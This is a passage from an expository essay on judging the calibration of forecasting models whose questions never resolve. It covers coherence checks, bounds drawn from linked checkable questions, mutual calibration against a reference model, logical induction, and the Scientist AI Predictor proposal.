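An evaluator can partly restore the value of the evidence by using checks that played no role in training or selection. Such checks show whether a model has become more coherent in general or has only learned to pass particular tests. For example, they showed that ArbitrageForecaster's negation repair doubled the size of its product rule violations. Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5-mini on negations that began "it is not the case that" and tested it on "it is false that." The median profit on the new wording was 0.0052, compared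 with almost zero on the familiar wording and 0.126 for the control, so most but not all of the improvement carried over.

A fixed list of held-out checks loses its value once developers optimise for it too. Paleka et al. and Andrews both suggest using a second model to search for new questions on which the first is likely to be incoherent. Dragonevskiy tested a simple version in which a small network divided its stake between four real bets and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The bets were not labelled as real or decoy, but by the end of training the network put 75 percent of its stake on the real ones, up from about half. The forecasting model trained against this network became about as coherent as the one trained against the exact calculation, although its accuracy on the chain questions was only 73.5 percent.

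Paleka and colleagues expect a model to find it hard to pass a wide variety of checks without a coherent picture of the world. This is plausible and a good reason to use many checks, but a coherent picture could still be wrong. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, for example, the bettor never used sets of three linked comparisons, in which A being higher than B and B being higher than C implies that A is higher than C. All four runs with the penalty had an average profit below 0.008 on these sets, compared with 0.020 for the control runs. The two collapsed runs therefore looked more coherent than the control even on a type of check they had never trained on. The collapse showed up on the chain questions, where Dragonevskiy knew the right answers.

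## What must be added before coherence can support a claim of calibration?

Coherence checks can't distinguish a forecaster who is right from one who is consistently wrong, so a claim of calibration also needs evidence about the world. For questions that never resolve, this evidence has to come indirectly from related questions that do resolve, another forecaster whose calibration we already trust, or a long record of settled bets. The anchor questions in Dragonevskiy's training and the drift of forecasts as news arrives both provide some such evidence.

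### Links to questions we can check

Suppose a ship sank years ago and nobody will ever know for certain why. A fire fierce enough to sink it would have left burn marks, which divers can look for. If we reliably know that the chance of finding burn marks is 10 percent, the chance that a fire sank the ship is at most 10 percent. A forecaster who gives a 40 percent chance both to finding burn marks and to fire being the cause is coherent, but the forecast for fire is at least 30 points too high.

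If the chance of burn marks is reliably 90 percent, the same link gives an upper limit of 90 percent, which rules out very little. Neither number gives a minimum, because burn marks could also come from a small fire that did no serious harm.

We can get a minimum by limiting the other explanations. Suppose that exactly one of a fire, a collision or a storm sank the ship. A collision would have left a dent in the hull, which has a 20 percent chance, and a storm would appear in weather records, which has a 30 percent chance. If burn marks have a 90 percent chance, the limits are:

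| Question | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Did a fire sink the ship? | 50% | 90% |
| Did a collision sink it? | 0% | 20% |
| Did a storm sink it? | 0% | 30% |
| Was the captain asleep? | 0% | 100% |

The minimum for a fire is 50 percent because a collision and a storm can account for at most 20 and 30 percent.

A linear program finds these limits for any set of links. As in the calculation of arbitrage profit, let π_j be the probability of atom j, and let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in that atom and 0 if it doesn't. For a hidden claim h, the program finds the smallest and largest values of:

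Σ_j M_hj π_j, where every π_j ≥ 0, Σ_j π_j = 1, and l_i ≤ Σ_j M_ij π_j ≤ u_i for each checkable question i

Here l_i and u_i are the lowest and highest probabilities that we consider reliable for question i. The three causes and three traces give twelve atoms, because each cause requires its own trace, while the other two traces may be present or absent. Dragonevskiy, who restates this method from Walley (1991), points out that a wide interval can honestly reflect ignorance. But if no distribution satisfies the constraints, the probabilities for the checkable questions are incoherent.

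The question of whether the captain was asleep has no link to the traces. We can divide each of the twelve atoms into an "asleep" part and an "awake" part, in any proportion, without changing the chance of any trace. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 100 percent, and adding more unrelated questions won't narrow it.

A hidden claim may also follow from several checkable claims. Its chance of being false is then at most the sum of their chances of being false. If ten premises each have a 99 percent chance of being true, the conclusion has at least a 90 percent chance, but if each premise has only a 90 percent chance, the lower bound is zero. Dragonevskiy proves a similar limit for long chains of reasoning, in which each step adds the uncertainty of its new premises and any incoherence in the step.

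Links like these can sometimes prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated on hidden claims. Suppose a forecaster gives 30 percent to each of 200 hidden claims, and each one implies a different checkable claim. If only 20 of the checkable claims turn out true, at most 20 of the hidden claims, or 10 percent, can be true, so the forecaster is miscalibrated even if we never learn which hidden claims are true. If 180 of the checkable claims turn out true, the share of true hidden claims could be anything from 0 to 90 percent, so 30 percent could be right or badly wrong.

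This method is weakest in its assumption of reliability, because a forecaster may be calibrated on checkable questions in general but not on those linked to hidden claims. For example, 100 of 1,000 checkable claims given 10 percent might come true, but those 100 could include 30 of the 50 that are linked to hidden claims. An evaluator should therefore score the linked questions separately.

Most links are also less strict than the ones in this example. If a fatal fire leaves visible burn marks only 80 percent of the time, a 10 percent chance of finding burn marks means the chance of a fatal fire is at most 0.1/0.8, or 12.5 percent. But the 80 percent is itself a forecast about fires that sink ships, and many hidden causes have too few confirmed cases to check such a number.

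### A second forecaster whose calibration we trust

A weaker but better-calibrated model can improve a stronger one. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this without any correct answers. In its example, two models forecast whether investments will double in value. The strong model gives 10 percent to half of the investments (group A) and 70 percent to the other half (group B). The weaker model, called the reference, gives 50 percent to all of them and is known to be calibrated, so half of all the investments will double. The strong model's forecasts average only 40 percent, so it can't be calibrated.

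Two models are "mutually calibrated" if some pattern of outcomes would make both of them calibrated at once. No such pattern exists here, so a bettor can profit by trading $1 tickets on the investments. In group A, the bettor buys each ticket at the strong model's price of 10 cents and sells it at the reference's price of 50 cents, gaining 40 cents. In group B, the strong model's price is 70 cents, so the bettor loses 20 cents on each ticket. The average profit is 10 cents per investment, whatever the outcomes. This profit comes from the disagreement between the models, so each may still be coherent on its own.

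Kong and colleagues connect this condition to results in economics. In 1976, Robert Aumann showed that people who share a prior, update correctly and openly know each other's probabilities can't disagree. In 1982, Milgrom and Stokey proved the no-trade theorem, which states that such people can't expect to profit by trading with each other on private information. Later work showed that two sets of forecasts could come from a shared prior exactly when they allow no arbitrage of this kind, which is the same condition as mutual calibration.

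The method corrects the strong model by replacing its forecasts of 10 and 70 percent with 20 and 80 percent, the closest pair that adds up to 100 percent. The forecasts must add up to 100 percent because half of all the investments will double and the groups are the same size. As in the repair of incoherent forecasts, the Brier score improves by at least the average squared change, which is 0.01 here. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated.

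The table shows the effect of this correction for three possible patterns of outcomes. In each of them, half of all the investments double.

| Share that doubles in A and in B | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The corrected model is calibrated only in the first row. In the last row its forecasts are completely backwards, and the method can't detect this because they no longer conflict with the reference. A reference that distinguished between the two groups would rule out more of these patterns.

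An error in the reference can also make the correction harmful. If only 40 percent of the investments double, the strong model's average was right all along, and the correction worsens its Brier score by 0.01. The correction helps only if more than 45 percent double, which means that the reference's average must be closer to the truth than the strong model's. For the general case, Kong and colleagues prove that:

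improvement ≥ A − B√ε

A is the improvement guaranteed by a perfect reference, B depends on how far the correction moves the forecasts, and ε measures the reference's calibration error.

They tested the method on open models from three families, each model with about 8 billion parameters. The reference was the base model, trained only to predict text, and the strong model was the "instruct" version, trained further as an assistant. They learned the correction from exam questions without using the answers, then tested it on other questions. The table shows the results on two of the three tests.

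| Test and model | Correct answers, base and instruct | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, instruct | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 77.2% and 82.5% | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| MMLU-Redux, Llama 3.1 | 65.4% and 70.9% | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| MMLU-Redux, Ministral 3 | 75.7% and 80.3% | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 83.2% and 82.8% | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 |
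| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 | 71.3% and 78.3% | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| CommonsenseQA, Ministral 3 | 69.9% and 75.4% | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

The correction reduced calibration error by 47 to 87 percent and the Brier score by 9 to 17 percent, while accuracy hardly changed. The reference didn't need to be perfect, since Ministral's base model was poorly calibrated on CommonsenseQA and the corrected model was still better calibrated than either original. A reference that always gave every option the same probability produced a much smaller improvement, so the base models did contribute useful information.

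The results for Llama were weaker. Temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts a model's confidence using known correct answers, reduced Llama's calibration error to 0.036 on MMLU-Redux and 0.047 on CommonsenseQA. Kong and colleagues think the base model was less informative here because it gave low confidence to an unusually large number of answers.

The full guarantee requires the reference to be calibrated on the same questions the strong model is answering. Kong and colleagues suggest relying on prior knowledge about the models or checking the reference on a small set of questions with known answers. Neither is easy for questions that never resolve. A base model's good calibration on exams is only weak evidence that its forecasts for 2100 are calibrated, and if we had strong evidence of that, we would already have solved the problem for one model.

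### Bets that settle over time

A Dutch book has to make money in every possible outcome. If bettors can also use bets that make money only in the outcome that actually occurs, a forecaster needs more than coherence to resist them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to define good reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved yet.

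The logical induction criterion applies to a forecaster that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a separate process gradually publishes proofs. Traders can buy and sell tickets at the forecaster's current probabilities, and a ticket pays $1 if its statement is true. Each trader must be efficient, which means the time it needs to choose its trades can't grow too quickly from day to day. A trader exploits the forecaster if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. The criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the forecaster.

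Some traders profit from inconsistencies in the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose a proof shows that at least one of two statements is true, although neither can be proved on its own. A ticket on each statement is worth $1 if that statement is true. If the forecaster gives the statements probabilities of 20 and 30 percent, a trader can buy both tickets for 50 cents, and together they are worth at least $1. A trader who did this every day could make unlimited gains, so a forecaster that meets the criterion must eventually raise its probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a forecaster becomes fully coherent in the limit.

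Other traders profit from forecasts that are coherent but wrong. Suppose the forecaster keeps giving an 80 percent probability to statements of a certain type, but only 60 percent of them are true. A trader can sell a ticket on each one for 80 cents and pay out 60 cents on average. By keeping its bets small until earlier ones have settled, the trader can limit its losses while its gains keep growing, so a forecaster who meets the criterion can't make this mistake forever.

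This leads to a theorem about calibration, which applies to any list of statements that a computer can generate efficiently and that will each eventually be proved or disproved. If the forecaster gives about 80 percent to infinitely many of them, the share of these that are true approaches about 80 percent, provided that this share converges.

The share of statements that turn out true doesn't always settle near the forecast probability, even when the forecasts are right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that the forecaster can't predict. The right probability for each statement is 50 percent, but after a block of a billion true statements, even a perfect forecaster looks very badly calibrated. In this case, their theorem guarantees only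 that the share of true statements keeps returning close to 50 percent, not that it stays there.

Traders can also stop a forecaster from faking calibration. A forecaster whose 80 percent claims come true too rarely could raise the average by assigning 80 percent to claims it knows are true. But a trader who can tell the two kinds of claim apart could buy tickets on the certain ones and sell tickets on the others.

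All these guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. A trader that makes a million dollars and then nothing more has not exploited the forecaster, because its gains are finite. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing the forecasts on any finite number of days does not affect whether a forecaster meets the criterion. A forecaster could therefore give absurd probabilities every day for the next hundred years and still meet it.

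They did find an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines the strategies of a growing number of traders and looks for probabilities at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. But the algorithm uses computing power very inefficiently, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the criterion as a partial solution to the problem that nobody can see every consequence of what they know, as in the earlier example of Fermat's Last Theorem.

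The calibration theorem also doesn't cover statements that no proof can ever settle. In the two-statement example, the trader could profit only because the prices of 20 and 30 cents contradicted the proof. If the forecaster gave the statements 60 and 40 percent, or 40 and 60, no proof would ever show which pair was better. The criterion stops the forecaster from becoming completely certain about such statements, but otherwise it mainly requires coherence. Unresolvable forecasting questions have the same problem, because a bet on them never pays out.

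### Learning about hidden facts from data

Bengio and colleagues propose to train an AI system, the Scientist AI Predictor, on a combination of data and coherence. The data consist of things that people have observed, but the Predictor would also give probabilities to facts that nobody has observed. The training would work as follows:

1. Software rewrites the data to separate what people said from what is true. For example, it records that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025, and treats the claim itself as a hidden statement that may be true or false.
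2. A second model, the Explainer, suggests hidden statements that might explain the data. If someone made a claim, the truth of that claim must be one of them.
3. The Predictor gives probabilities to the hidden statements, and training adjusts these to explain the data better. The training also penalises explanations whose probabilities don't fit together.

The target of this training is the Bayesian posterior, which comes from updating a prior over causal models of the world on all the data. The prior favours simpler models. The training loss is zero only if every answer matches the posterior.

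The Predictor can answer a question by averaging over possible explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an earlier version of the proposal, which weights each theory's prediction by the theory's posterior probability. This weighted average follows the law of total probability, which Potash used to test current models that lack this training.

Bengio and colleagues claim that with enough data and computation, the Predictor would come close to the posterior and rarely be much more confident than it. For example, the Predictor would very rarely give a claim more than 95 percent when the posterior gives it less than 90 percent. They call such a Predictor "accurate", but they measure its accuracy against the posterior, not actual outcomes.

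Their case for accuracy rests on several assumptions:

- At least one of the causal models that the prior allows is correct.
- The data keep providing more information about which models are correct.
- The Predictor interprets hidden statements as people intend, so that "X is true" doesn't come to mean "people say X".
- Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions that people will ask it.

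The result about overconfidence depends largely on the last assumption and follows in a few lines once we accept it, but it is unclear how to verify that assumption for questions about hidden facts.

Bengio and colleagues support the third assumption by arguing that facts usually cause people's beliefs. A single fact can then explain what many people say, which is simpler than a separate explanation for each person. This argument seems weaker for popular misconceptions, because a shared source of error might explain them just as simply. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing the assumption with pairs of questions, one about whether a claim is true and the other about whether someone made it.

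The posterior also depends on the prior, and coherence doesn't determine which prior to use. Suppose three people assert a claim that started with a 50 percent chance of being true. One theory is that each person checked it independently and would assert it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent if it were false. Under this theory, the claim has a 99.9 percent chance of being true. The other theory is that they are repeating a popular belief and would have asserted the claim either way, which leaves its chance at 50 percent.

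| Prior chance that they checked independently | Posterior chance that they did | Posterior chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 63% |
| 90% | 77% | 88% |

Both rows are coherent and use the same data. Coherence ensures that a forecaster combines the two theories correctly, but it gives no reason to start with 50 percent instead of 90. Better data, such as how often the same people had been right about claims that someone later checked, could reduce the difference. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient, and their theorems don't establish whether it would assign enough probability to the dangers that matter most.
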